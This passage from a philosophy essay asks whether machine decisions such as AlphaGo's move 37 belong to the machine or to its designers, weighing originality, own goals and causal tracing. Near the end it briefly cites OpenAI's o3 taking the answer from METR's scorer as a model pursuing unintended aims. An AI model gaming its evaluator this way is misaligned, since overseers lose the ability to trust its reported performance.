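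The criterion allows for degrees. Samuel's program found its own weights for terms that Samuel supplied, so its judgement of a position was partly its own and partly his. An agent that copies a teammate's cheat has learned something, but the teammate's work explains most of the result. People also differ in degree, since a cook who invents a sauce contributes more to it than one who follows a recipe.

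It also answers the objection that AlphaGo's designers supplied all its options by supplying the legal moves. In Kalis and colleagues' sense, the legal moves were only possibilities, and a move came closest to being an option when the search began comparing it with others.

Even a thermostat that learns when a family gets up would meet this low standard. But an option can be trivial and still be one's own, like most people's choice of breakfast.

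#### The system has goals of its own

Move 37 fails this criterion because DeepMind set AlphaGo the goal of winning. Unlike Lee Sedol, AlphaGo could neither choose to play Go nor decide to stop. Jaeger and colleagues would say that any algorithm fails, since they think only living things have goals of their own.

This difference is important, but it concerns why each player was at the board. Once the game began, both were trying to win by rules that neither had written. An architect who designs a school for a town council also works towards a goal that someone else set, and the design is still the architect's. People may need their own goals to decide what to pursue, but having those goals doesn't make every option they find their own, since someone who wants to win a game can do it with a move that a friend whispered.

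### Tracing a decision back to its maker

Samuel held that a machine's intentions are those of its programmer, and one can argue the same about its decisions. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaGo's search, chose its training games and rewarded it for winning, so every cause of move 37 seems to lead back to them.

By the same reasoning, the credit for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game would go to the parents who gave him his genes and the teachers who taught him to play, and then to their parents and teachers. Unless the human will is exempt, as Samuel thought, the argument implies that nobody's decisions are their own, including those of the programmers he wanted to credit with the machine's decisions.

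The best reply is that designers choose a machine's goals deliberately. DeepMind decided that AlphaGo would try to win. Evolution did not plan for Lee to play Go, and his teachers could influence his goals but not set them. On this view, AlphaGo served DeepMind's purpose in a way that Lee did not serve anyone else's.

This reply is right that machines differ from most people, but the difference doesn't settle who came up with the option. Suppose parents decide before their daughter is born that she will be a violinist, and raise her so that she never wants anything else. We might doubt that the ambition is fully her own. But if she discovers a new fingering for a difficult passage at 30, the discovery is hers. Her parents chose only the goal, and they may not even play the violin. Similarly, DeepMind gave AlphaGo the goal of winning but did not choose move 37.

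A defender of the reply could add that the violinist might come to question her ambition and give it up, whereas AlphaGo could not question winning. This is a good reason to deny that AlphaGo had goals of its own. But it is not a reason to credit the violinist's parents with the fingering or DeepMind with move 37, because neither had thought of them.

The reply is also weaker for systems whose goals nobody set directly. AlphaGo's designers could state its goal in a line of code, but developers of language models choose the training text and the rewards, and the resulting model may pursue things they did not intend. When OpenAI's o3 took the answer from METR's scorer, it was not carrying out a purpose OpenAI had deliberately given it. OpenAI may still be responsible for the behaviour without having chosen it, as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite.
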